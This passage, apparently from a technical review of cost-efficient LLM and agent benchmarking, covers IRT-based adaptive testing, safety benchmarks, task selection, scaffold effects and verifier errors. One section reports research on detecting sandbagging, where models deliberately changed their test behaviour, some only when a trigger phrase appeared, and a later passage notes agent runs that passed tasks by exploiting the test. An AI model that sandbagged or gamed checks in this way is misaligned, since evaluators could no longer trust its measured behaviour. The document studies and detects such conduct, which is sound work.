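An adaptive test needs an item bank, a collection of items whose difficulty and discrimination the evaluator has already estimated with item response theory. The usual procedure is:

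1. Start with a prior for the model's ability, normally with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Run the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate.
3. Update the estimate and its standard error using the answer.
4. Stop if the standard error has reached its target or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

One common update takes the most likely ability given the prior and all the answers so far. In the 2PL, this is the θ that solves

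θ = sum of a × (result - p) over the items run

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p is the chance of passing at θ. The standard error is roughly 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the prior.

Suppose every item in a large bank has a discrimination of 2 and the difficulties are spread evenly from -3 to 3. The test starts with an item of difficulty 0, and the model passes it. The equation becomes θ = 2(1 - p), which gives θ = 0.52. At that value p is 0.74, and 2 × 0.26 = 0.52. The next item therefore has a difficulty of about 0.5.

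| Step | Item difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Fail | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Pass | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Each of these items adds at most 1 unit of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 11 items, and reaching 0.1 takes at least 99. A random item from this bank would give about a third as much information about this model on average, so a test of randomly chosen items would need about three times as many.

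Adaptive selection helps most when models differ widely in ability. In the earlier example, 25 items of difficulty 0 gave a standard error of 0.20 for an average model but 0.75 for one with an ability of 2. An adaptive test of the same length would get close to 0.20 for both. If all the models had abilities near 0, the fixed set would do just as well.

### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to follow models during training, when their abilities change greatly. They fitted a 2PL model to each of the six benchmarks in an old version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from 102 models. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models.

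The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with two kinds of random sampling. One scores models by their plain average and the other by an IRT ability estimate, so comparing the two shows how much of any improvement comes from the scoring alone. Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same skill. Variation measures how much the score jumps between checkpoints, relative to its total change over training. A score that only rose would have a variation of about 1.

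| Items | Rank distance: random | Random with IRT | Fluid | Variation: random | Random with IRT | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, while adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in variation. With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly changes the rank distance. The results for random selection got worse from 50 to 100 items, so small differences in this table may be noise.

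tinyBenchmarks and metabench also use IRT, but with fixed subsets. Their rank distances were 9.8 and 8.7, close to Fluid's 8.7 and 8.6 with the same numbers of items. Their variation was three to five times as high.

Fluid Benchmarking also mostly avoids items with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, 100 random items included 0.75 known labeling errors on average, compared with 0.01 for 100 adaptively chosen items.

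Hofmann and colleagues used a fixed number of items in most tests, but also tried stopping once the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. Under this rule, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through. All six models were base models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well the method separates frontier models.

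### ATLAS

Li, Tang and colleagues applied adaptive testing to finished models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted a 3PL to results from 3,467 to 4,680 models and tested it on 386 to 521 others. Their method, ATLAS, picks each item after the first at random from the five most informative, which spreads use over more of the bank. It stops once the standard error reaches a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

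With a target of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by an average of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about -3 for the weakest models to 3 for the strongest. The table also shows the error after converting abilities to benchmark scores with p-IRT, the method from tinyBenchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items, ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random items |
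|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS matched or beat 100 random items at estimating ability on all five benchmarks, using fewer items each time. Its advantage was much less consistent at estimating benchmark scores. On HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, ATLAS got similar score errors with about half as many items. On GSM8K, its error was 50% higher, more than the smaller number of items would explain. On WinoGrande, every method tested had an error of about 5 points regardless of the number of items, which suggests that the IRT model limited accuracy.

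The reported standard errors also seem too small. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size would be about 0.08, but the actual average was about 0.15 on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Overestimated discriminations and correlations between items that ability doesn't explain would both make the standard errors too small. An evaluator should therefore check a stopping rule on models with full results before relying on it.

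### Fixed and adaptive tests on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose three fixed 25-item safety tests were described earlier, also ran adaptive tests on the same eight benchmarks, which contain more than 5,000 questions. The fixed tests ranked new models with a Spearman's rho of 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for handling of contextual harm, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random sets of the same size.

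The adaptive tests could be even shorter. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and ranked models with a rho of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the error was only 4% to 21% lower. With 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

On the combined score over all eight benchmarks, the adaptive test had a lower error than random selection at every size, although the difference was negligible beyond 100 items. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower, and random selection needed about 55 items to match it. The fixed set did worse than random selection on this score beyond 50 items.

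An adaptive test can't treat all these benchmarks as measures of a single ability. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that only look harmful. Models' abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at -0.67 to -0.77 with their abilities on the other two. If a test put all these items on one scale, a model that refuses often would look strong on some items and weak on others.

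Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety benchmarks. On five of them, it reached a rho of at least 0.90, while fixed sets of the same sizes chosen by the greedy rule reached between 0.85 and 0.90. Comparing at these sizes slightly favors the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, 68 adaptive items reached only 0.70, compared with 0.84 for a fixed set required to include a spread of difficulties.

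### Detecting changed models from their answers

The same IRT models can show when a model's answers don't fit its estimated ability. If two items both have a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 78% chance of passing the easy one (difficulty -1) and failing the hard one (difficulty 1). The chance of the reverse is only 1.4%, although both patterns give the same score and the same ability estimate. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely a whole pattern of answers is.

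Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had instructed to be as cautious as possible because an evaluation was under way. Deliberately changing performance during a test is called sandbagging. Some models changed their behavior on every item, while others changed it only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered models, person-fit caught 90% of the category-specific cases and 97% of the triggered ones. It caught only 35% of the models that had changed on every item, because their answers resembled those of a consistently stricter model. Comparing a new ability estimate from 40 items with an older one caught 84% of these models. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind, though using both probably causes more false alarms.

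An API provider may also replace a model without announcing it. A 40-item ability test distinguished 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The models in the 41 remaining pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 individual items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers to 500 chosen items, matched them to old records, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They didn't test models trained to evade these checks.

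Adaptive tests are poorly suited to person-fit checks. They mostly use items that the model has about a 50% chance of passing, so no pattern of answers is very surprising. The sandbagging test instead used a fixed set of 196 HarmBench items. An evaluator who wants to run person-fit checks on an adaptive test could add some very easy and very hard items.

### Continuous scores and adaptive ranking

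The 2PL works only for passes and failures, but evaluators often grade summaries and translations on a continuous scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1. They assume that a model's score on an item is normally distributed, with

mean = 1 / (1 + e^(-(θ - b)))

variance = k × mean × (1 - mean)

Here k measures how noisy the scores are. The information in an item is approximately mean × (1 - mean)/k, so the most informative item is still one on which the model is expected to score about 0.5. With k = 0.1, a typical value in the study, that item gives 2.5 units of information, compared with at most 0.25 for a pass/fail item with a discrimination of 1.

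The method ranks several models at once and stops testing when the order is clear. It calculates the probability that each model is better than the one ranked just below it. Suppose two models have estimated abilities of 0.8 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the difference between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so the probability that the first model is better is 96%. The default rule requires 97.5%, so testing continues.

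Testing either model would help, and the method accounts for the price of each. If the cheaper model's standard error falls to 0.15, the probability reaches 97.7% without running the expensive model again. If the budget runs out first, the method reports a tie.

Balkır and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of dataset and metric, using five datasets. They used 17 models to estimate the item parameters and ranked four others, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model. The average Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.75 for the adaptive method, 0.71 for a fixed set of highly discriminating items and 0.62 for random selection. The adaptive method and the fixed set each did best on four of the nine combinations.

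When the adaptive method declared one model better, it was right 99% of the time. But it reported ties for 51% of the pairs, and only 26% were ties on the full dataset. Stopping early and favoring cheaper models reduced the cost by 39% compared with testing every model on the same number of items, but it also lowered tau from 0.78 to 0.75.

In a harder test, the new models came from different families than the source models. The adaptive method had an average tau of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set. The fixed set ranked the models perfectly on five combinations but partly in reverse on both TruthfulQA metrics. This test had only three new models, which form three pairs, so ranking one pair in the wrong order reduces tau from 1 to 0.33.

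Errors also accumulate when each pair of models is checked separately. Balkır and colleagues calculate that, with a 5% error rate per comparison, a ranking of five equally good models would have an 18% chance of containing at least one false difference. Repeating an ordinary significance test and stopping once it finds a significant difference also raises the error rate, so Ling and colleagues call for rules designed for sequential testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule for stopping early on new benchmarks that have no item bank, based on the answers collected so far.

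### Practical costs

To calibrate their adaptive test, Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperature settings, equivalent to 68 full evaluations. They estimate that the test makes up for this after about 70 new evaluations, compared with running the whole dataset every time. But an evaluator could use a random subset instead. Suppose 100 random items would be accurate enough on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and an adaptive test needs 20. The adaptive test then saves 80 responses per new model, so it would take 850 new models to make up for the 68,000 responses used in calibration.

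In some subjects, items can be calibrated with answers from people instead of models. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 2,815 private medical questions calibrated with answers from more than 40,000 students. They tested 38 models and stopped each test when the standard error fell to 0.3. The adaptive tests used 1.3% of the items, and their estimates correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the full bank. Both sets of estimates rely on the same item difficulties, which came from the students' answers, so the correlation doesn't show that these difficulties are right for AI models.

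Calibration also goes out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than all the source models will quickly reach the items that no source model solved. These items all have the same difficulty rating in the bank, so the test can no longer match items to the model's ability.

An evaluator can run a fixed subset in parallel, but an adaptive test requires waiting for each answer before choosing the next item. If each item is an agent task that takes three hours, 41 items in sequence take about five days. Choosing several items at a time shortens the test but makes it somewhat less precise.

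A well-matched adaptive test gives each model items that it passes about half the time, so plain averages can't rank the models, and the ranking depends entirely on the fitted item parameters. If the bank has the wrong difficulty for an item, the error largely cancels when two models both run the item, but not when only one does. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of which items each model ran, because nobody can reproduce the result without them.

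Adaptive tests reuse the same informative items, and Fluid Benchmarking starts every test with the same one. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could predict which items will appear and train models on them. On HellaSwag, two models tested with ATLAS shared 11% of their items on average, while random tests of the same length shared less than 1%. Adaptive testing still exposes items less than a reused fixed subset, in which every model runs the same items.

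### When a fixed subset is better

A fixed subset is usually better when the evaluator can run more than about 50 items per model. Evidence from safety benchmarks suggests that adaptive selection has little advantage at that point, and a random subset needs no calibration. Fixed subsets are also better for slow tasks, for models that are close in ability, and for public comparisons where readers want to see how models answered the same questions. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise recommend fixed subsets when comparability and simplicity matter most.

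An adaptive test has few items to choose from on a small benchmark. Li and colleagues ran ATLAS on individual MMLU subjects with a target standard error of 0.1, and it used all 77 available items in college chemistry and all 90 in US foreign policy.

Adaptive testing makes most sense when there are many checkpoints or models of widely different ability, items run quickly, the budget is roughly 10 to 50 items per model, and the item bank is well calibrated. Multistage testing is a compromise that keeps some of the benefits of both adaptive and fixed tests. For example, every model could first run the same ten items, then get an easy, medium or hard fixed set depending on its score. This takes only two rounds, and models that get the same second set can be compared on identical items.

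## Choosing tasks for agent benchmarks

An agent benchmark usually has tens or hundreds of items instead of thousands, and each item is a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase. Each item costs much more to run, and the same agent may pass it on one attempt and fail it on the next. The result also depends on the scaffold, not only the model. Even BestRand had larger errors on agent benchmarks than on others.

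### What small, expensive benchmarks can show

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of agent runs. One HAL benchmark, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 tasks in which an agent must resolve a real issue in a software project. The median run cost $163, and the average cost per task ranged from $0.08 for the cheapest agent to $32 for the most expensive. One median-priced run on each of seven HAL benchmarks would cost about $800.

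Even at these prices, the evaluator gets few tasks for comparing agents. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated the smallest difference in scores that a benchmark with n tasks can confirm. If two equally good agents get different results on m tasks, the chance that the same agent wins all m is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 6.25% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. To pass a test at the 5% level, an agent must therefore win at least six more tasks than the other, a gap of 6/n. With the 48 SWE-bench tasks in the study, that is 12.5 percentage points.

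Two real agents usually each solve some tasks that the other fails. A simulation that allowed for this found that the true gap between them had to be 20.7 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it. On AssistantBench, which had 33 tasks, the smallest gap detectable in the best case was 18.2 points, which was larger than the gap between the best and worst agents.

An evaluator can also save money by ending runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts whether an agent will succeed from its first steps, using signals learned from other agents on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench and another benchmark, Toolathlon, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps. Its predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and Spearman's rho between the resulting ranking and the ranking from full runs was at least 0.959. Dropping tasks saves more, but an evaluator could do both.

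### More tasks or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can try many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. With k tasks and r runs of each, the variance of an agent's score is

B/k + W/(k × r)

where B measures how much the agent's chance of passing differs between tasks, and W measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, which is enough data to estimate W and B. The agent succeeded in 19.5% of the runs, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for 34% of the variance. The total variance of one run is 0.195 × 0.805 = 0.157, so W is about 0.053 and B is about 0.104.

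Suppose the evaluator can do 120 runs. The table shows the standard error of the score for four ways to allocate them. In the last column, the finite-population correction applies to B because the evaluator wants the score on these 128 tasks only.

| Tasks × runs of each | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 120 × 1 | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |
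| 60 × 2 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 × 3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 30 × 4 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

Running new tasks is better than repeating old ones in every row, because a new task reduces both parts of the variance, while a repeat reduces only the second. New tasks are also better when comparing two agents on shared tasks, but the advantage is smaller because both agents tend to fail the same hard tasks.

Repeats become useful once the evaluator has run every task. With 256 runs, two per task, the standard error for benchmark accuracy falls to 1.4 points. Repeats can also be worthwhile if each new task needs set-up, such as building its software environment. With this agent's variances, two runs per task beat one only if setting up a task costs about four times as much as running it.

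Small score differences take many repeated runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues that covers ten runs each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark from which the Mini set was drawn. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

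The evaluator does not have to spread repeats evenly across tasks. The coding agent failed 83 of its 128 tasks in all eight runs and passed 10 in all eight, so repeats matter mainly on the other 35. If the evaluator ran the 93 predictable tasks once each and split the remaining 163 of the 256 runs among the 35, the standard error would fall from 1.4 to about 0.9 points.

*JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that control robots, ran the 23 least reliable of its 42 tasks four times each and the rest once, for 111 episodes. The overall score varied less than when every task ran three times, which took 126 episodes. The study averaged the runs within each task before computing the overall score, so the repeated tasks did not get extra weight. A much stronger or weaker agent may be unreliable on different tasks, so evaluators should use agents of similar ability to choose which tasks to repeat.

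### Results depend on the scaffold

Neither more tasks nor more repeats can show how a model would do in a different scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters. They define reliability as the share of the variance in measured performance that comes from the differences the evaluator wants to measure. For ranking models on k tasks with s scaffolds, it is

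reliability = M / (M + T/k + S/s + E/(k × s))

M is the variance in the models' overall ability. T measures how much the models' relative strength changes from task to task, and S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. E is the remaining variation.

Here is an invented example with M = 1, T = 2, S = 0.5 and E = 3.3:

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one scaffold | 50 | 0.62 |
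| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks, each in two scaffolds | 50 | 0.72 |

A second scaffold improves the ranking of models more than any number of extra tasks, at no extra cost per model.

Hardy and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks without adding scaffolds would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 for a ranking meant to hold across different kinds of agent work. These projections are uncertain because each HAL benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

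An evaluator choosing a product can test each candidate in the scaffold it will ship with. To claim that one model is better than another, the evaluator should run both in several scaffolds.

### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga proposes keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier runs passed. These tasks have higher pair counts and, in the 1PL, higher Fisher information.

The largest dataset came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds each attempted all 89 tasks five times. The other seven benchmarks came from HAL and had 13 to 38 agents each, mostly with one attempt per task.

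The table leaves out SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The column for later agents comes from a test that selected tasks by applying the rule only to agents submitted before each new one. The last two columns average over several tests, including some on scaffolds not used to select the tasks. "Random" is the mean for random subsets of the same size.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Median saving per agent | Rho, later agents | Rho, all tests | Rho, random |
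|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | Unknown | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | $70 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | $95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | $39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | $10 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | $44 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
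| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | 95 | $189 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and would save about $447 per agent on the six benchmarks with cost data. It ranked agents much better than random selection did on the last three benchmarks. It also avoids the risk of drawing a poor random subset, the worst of which had a rho of only 0.54 on Online Mind2Web.

The test on later agents was most demanding for Terminal-Bench, where 51 agents joined in the three and a half months after launch, using 17 new types of scaffold. The rule ranked them well, but random subsets did equally well on this benchmark, and even the worst of them had a rho of 0.96. The test allowed the list of tasks to change with every new agent, whereas Ndzomga recommends keeping the list fixed and replacing it if rho falls below 0.75 on an occasional full run. The test therefore does not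 show how long a fixed list would last.

A high rho also means that the subset reproduces some of the chance effects in the full benchmark's ranking. On CORE-Bench Hard, the average correlation between results on two tasks is only 0.10. Scores on a second set of 45 similar tasks would have a correlation of about 45 × 0.10/(1 + 44 × 0.10) = 0.83 with scores on the original 45. The 15 kept tasks reached 0.90 because they are part of the benchmark whose ranking they predict.

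Estimated scores were much less reliable than rankings. When the agents came from a new scaffold, estimates from even the best selection method for each benchmark explained on average only 65% of the variance in scores on the full benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, the estimates were worse than giving every agent the average score. A new scaffold can raise or lower the scores of all the agents that use it, which changes their scores more than their order. Ndzomga therefore recommends using the reduced set to report only rankings, not scores.

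The rule failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were in the 30–70% range. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify, Ndzomga suggests widening the range to 25–75%, and then to 15–85%. The rule also needs full results from five to ten agents to start, and from about 15 for a stable list.

Choosing tasks by pass rate can remove most of a topic. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the tested systems passed each of 28 tasks, and 26 of those tasks were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. The paper's subset instead takes five tasks from each of eight areas. It needs 17% of the full benchmark's runs, and its ranking of the systems has a Kendall's tau of 0.95 with the full ranking. Other balanced subsets of this size ranked the systems almost as well, but the chosen one estimated scores more accurately.

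Skipping hard tasks also makes agents look cheaper than they are. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found that tasks with pass rates below 30% cost $4.38 per attempt on average, compared with $2.59 for medium tasks, which have pass rates between 30% and 70%. Estimating the cost of a full run from the medium tasks alone would therefore give a figure about 20% too low. The rule also saves more than Ndzomga's figures show, because those figures are based on every task costing the same.

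### How many tasks it takes to choose between two agents

A high rho across many agents may be little help in deciding whether agent A is better than agent B. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied this by replaying completed benchmarks in many random task orders and stopping partway.

At each stopping point, the main rule resamples the observed tasks and reaches a conclusion only if at least 95% of the resamples agree. It also requires each group of tasks to make up roughly the same share of the observed tasks as of the full benchmark. The groups are software repositories for SWE-bench, difficulty levels within each test split for AppWorld (tasks using everyday apps), and domains such as airlines and retail for tau-bench. If either condition fails, the comparison stays unresolved.

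Huang counts a share of the tasks as sufficient if the rule contradicts the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases in each direction, reaches a conclusion without covering the groups at most 5% of the time, and leaves at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The table shows the smallest sufficient share for testing whether A is better at all, by more than 5 points, or by more than 10 points, with one column for each test.

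| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Not reached by 95% | 55% | 35% |

On both SWE-bench versions, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep errors low, but only because the rule left 94% of comparisons unresolved on Verified and 56% on Lite.

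The rule seems too cautious near the end of a benchmark, because ordinary resampling treats the finished tasks as a small sample from a much larger supply even when few tasks remain. Suppose 285 of 300 tasks are finished and the two agents disagree on a fifth of them. The rule would need a lead of about 12 tasks to conclude that A is better, but the last 15 tasks would typically change the lead by only about two. An evaluator who wants to predict the full benchmark's result could therefore stop much earlier than these figures suggest. The caution is appropriate for a claim about similar tasks in general.

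A partial run can support the same decision as the full benchmark without representing every group. When Huang forced a decision after a random quarter of the tasks, 99.96% of the runs on AppWorld and SWE-bench Lite failed the coverage requirement. Most of these failures were probably minor, because a run fails if any group is one task short. A random quarter would leave out an entire group of 50 tasks less than once in a million draws, but it would leave out a repository with three tasks about 42% of the time. When each group was allowed to be one task short, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead.

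Running the cheapest tasks first caused more serious problems. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it always failed the coverage requirement. It also missed four of the five leads of more than 5 points and both leads of more than 10. These results come from only four agents.

A subset that covers every group can still lead to the wrong decision. *MemRiskBench* (2026) sampled tasks from every type of risk, but its subset detected only about a third of the high-risk models.

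### Why top agents tie

Even a complete run may not separate the best agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) grouped agents into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the best one in the current tier. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, they spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier.

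This differs from ordinary saturation because each agent still failed many tasks. With 500 tasks, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more, but the largest gap between adjacent agents in the SWE-bench top ten was 1.4 points. A smaller subset could reproduce the order of these ten agents, but that order is mostly noise.

The problem gets worse when the verifier, the automatic check that decides whether an agent passed, is faulty. When researchers strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions failed. This share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, while adjacent agents on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

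Correcting these errors reduced the top tier from 23 of the 30 best agents to 5 and reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so better tests helped to identify a leading group but not to order neighboring agents. Faulty tests can also distort task selection, since a task whose tests accept wrong solutions will look easier than it is.

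### Measuring how well and how cheaply agents succeed

Some tests measure a quantity and then reduce it to pass or fail. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a database query. The test measures the query's running time but records only whether it meets a threshold. An agent whose query barely meets the threshold gets the same score as one whose query runs ten times faster.

Dong and colleagues propose keeping the quantity and scoring it as

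score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A run that fails the validity check gets 0. Suppose a query takes 8 seconds at first and 4 seconds with the reference solution. An agent that reduces it to 4 seconds scores 1, and one that reaches 2 seconds scores log(1/4)/log(1/2) = 2.

The main evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests. The top ten models formed one tier when they were scored pass/fail on matching the median human contestant, and three tiers when they were given a graded score. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newest models but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

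They also repeated 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each, for about $115. Pass/fail results did not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All their runs passed a task about optimizing a financial calculation, but Opus achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two only 1.3 times. Overall, however, measured quantities such as speedup separated only four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail results, and the evidence for the extra pair was weak. Two runs by the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by exploiting the test, and both stood out in the measured quantities.

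This approach has limited use on existing benchmarks. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and a sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks contained none. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, graded scoring produced three tiers, while pass-or-fail scoring produced four.

Cost can separate agents that tie on success. Among the tied top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the four with standard prices had median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per run. Dong and colleagues advise reporting cost separately, because a combined score would mostly rank agents by price.

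Srinivasan and Menzies asked which accuracy gains justify a higher cost. They listed the agents that no cheaper agent matched or beat, then compared each with the next more expensive one on the list. In 27 of 35 comparisons across seven benchmarks, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate agent cost $170.78 and an agent 14.6 points behind it cost $34.16. With only 48 tasks, that lead was not enough to confirm that the more expensive agent was better, though this doesn't mean the two are equally good.

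They also tested successive halving, which chooses which agents to keep spending money on instead of choosing a fixed list of tasks. It gives every agent the same small budget, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. Testing all 34 agents on all 48 tasks would cost about $5,400. With successive halving, it cost $354 to choose, 80% of the time, an affordable agent that the data could not distinguish from the best affordable one. Reaching the same rate cost $756 with random tasks and $655 with tasks of medium difficulty.

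However, that target is lenient. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the highest-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time. The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew in advance what each run would cost. Without this knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks.

Published costs need checking too. One SWE-bench run was listed at $489 but came to $42 when recalculated, apparently because the leaderboard counted reused input twice.

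### Using the record of how agents worked

An agent's trajectory is the log of its actions and what it observed after each one. When two agents fail the same task for different reasons, their trajectories may show the difference. Two methods published in September 2026 use trajectories to choose software tasks.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, designed theirs for developers who repeatedly test new versions of one agent. It works as follows:

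1. Group the tasks by how many earlier runs passed them.
2. Remove words such as "passed" from the trajectories, so that they don't reveal the result.
3. Turn each trajectory into an embedding.
4. In each group, keep the tasks closest to the average, in proportion to the group's size.

The table shows the median root mean squared error, in points, over many test sets. Each test set had 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a 10% subset had 25.

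| Selection | New model, 10% of tasks | New model, 30% | New scaffold, 10% | New scaffold, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Random within groups of past results | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Closest trajectories within those groups | 4.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Grouping tasks by past results gives most of the improvement. Adding trajectories to a 10% subset helps about as much as running six more tasks for a new model, but only as much as running one or two more for a new scaffold. With 10% of the tasks, trajectories also reduced the largest error for a new model from 9.6 points, for a typical grouped random draw, to 8.6.

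*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng et al., 2026) presents PTA-IRT, a method that uses the results of many earlier agents to estimate the scores and ranking of new ones. A language model summarizes what each earlier agent explored and changed, and PTA-IRT uses these summaries to adjust each task's difficulty and discrimination in a four-parameter IRT model. It then groups tasks by past pass rate and keeps the most informative ones in each group. A new agent runs only the chosen tasks, and PTA-IRT needs only its pass or fail result on each.

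The study compared PTA-IRT with seven other IRT-based methods but not with random sampling. The last column of the table therefore gives the average error expected from randomly chosen tasks, calculated with the standard error formula for an agent that solves half the benchmark. Random sampling has its largest error at that score.

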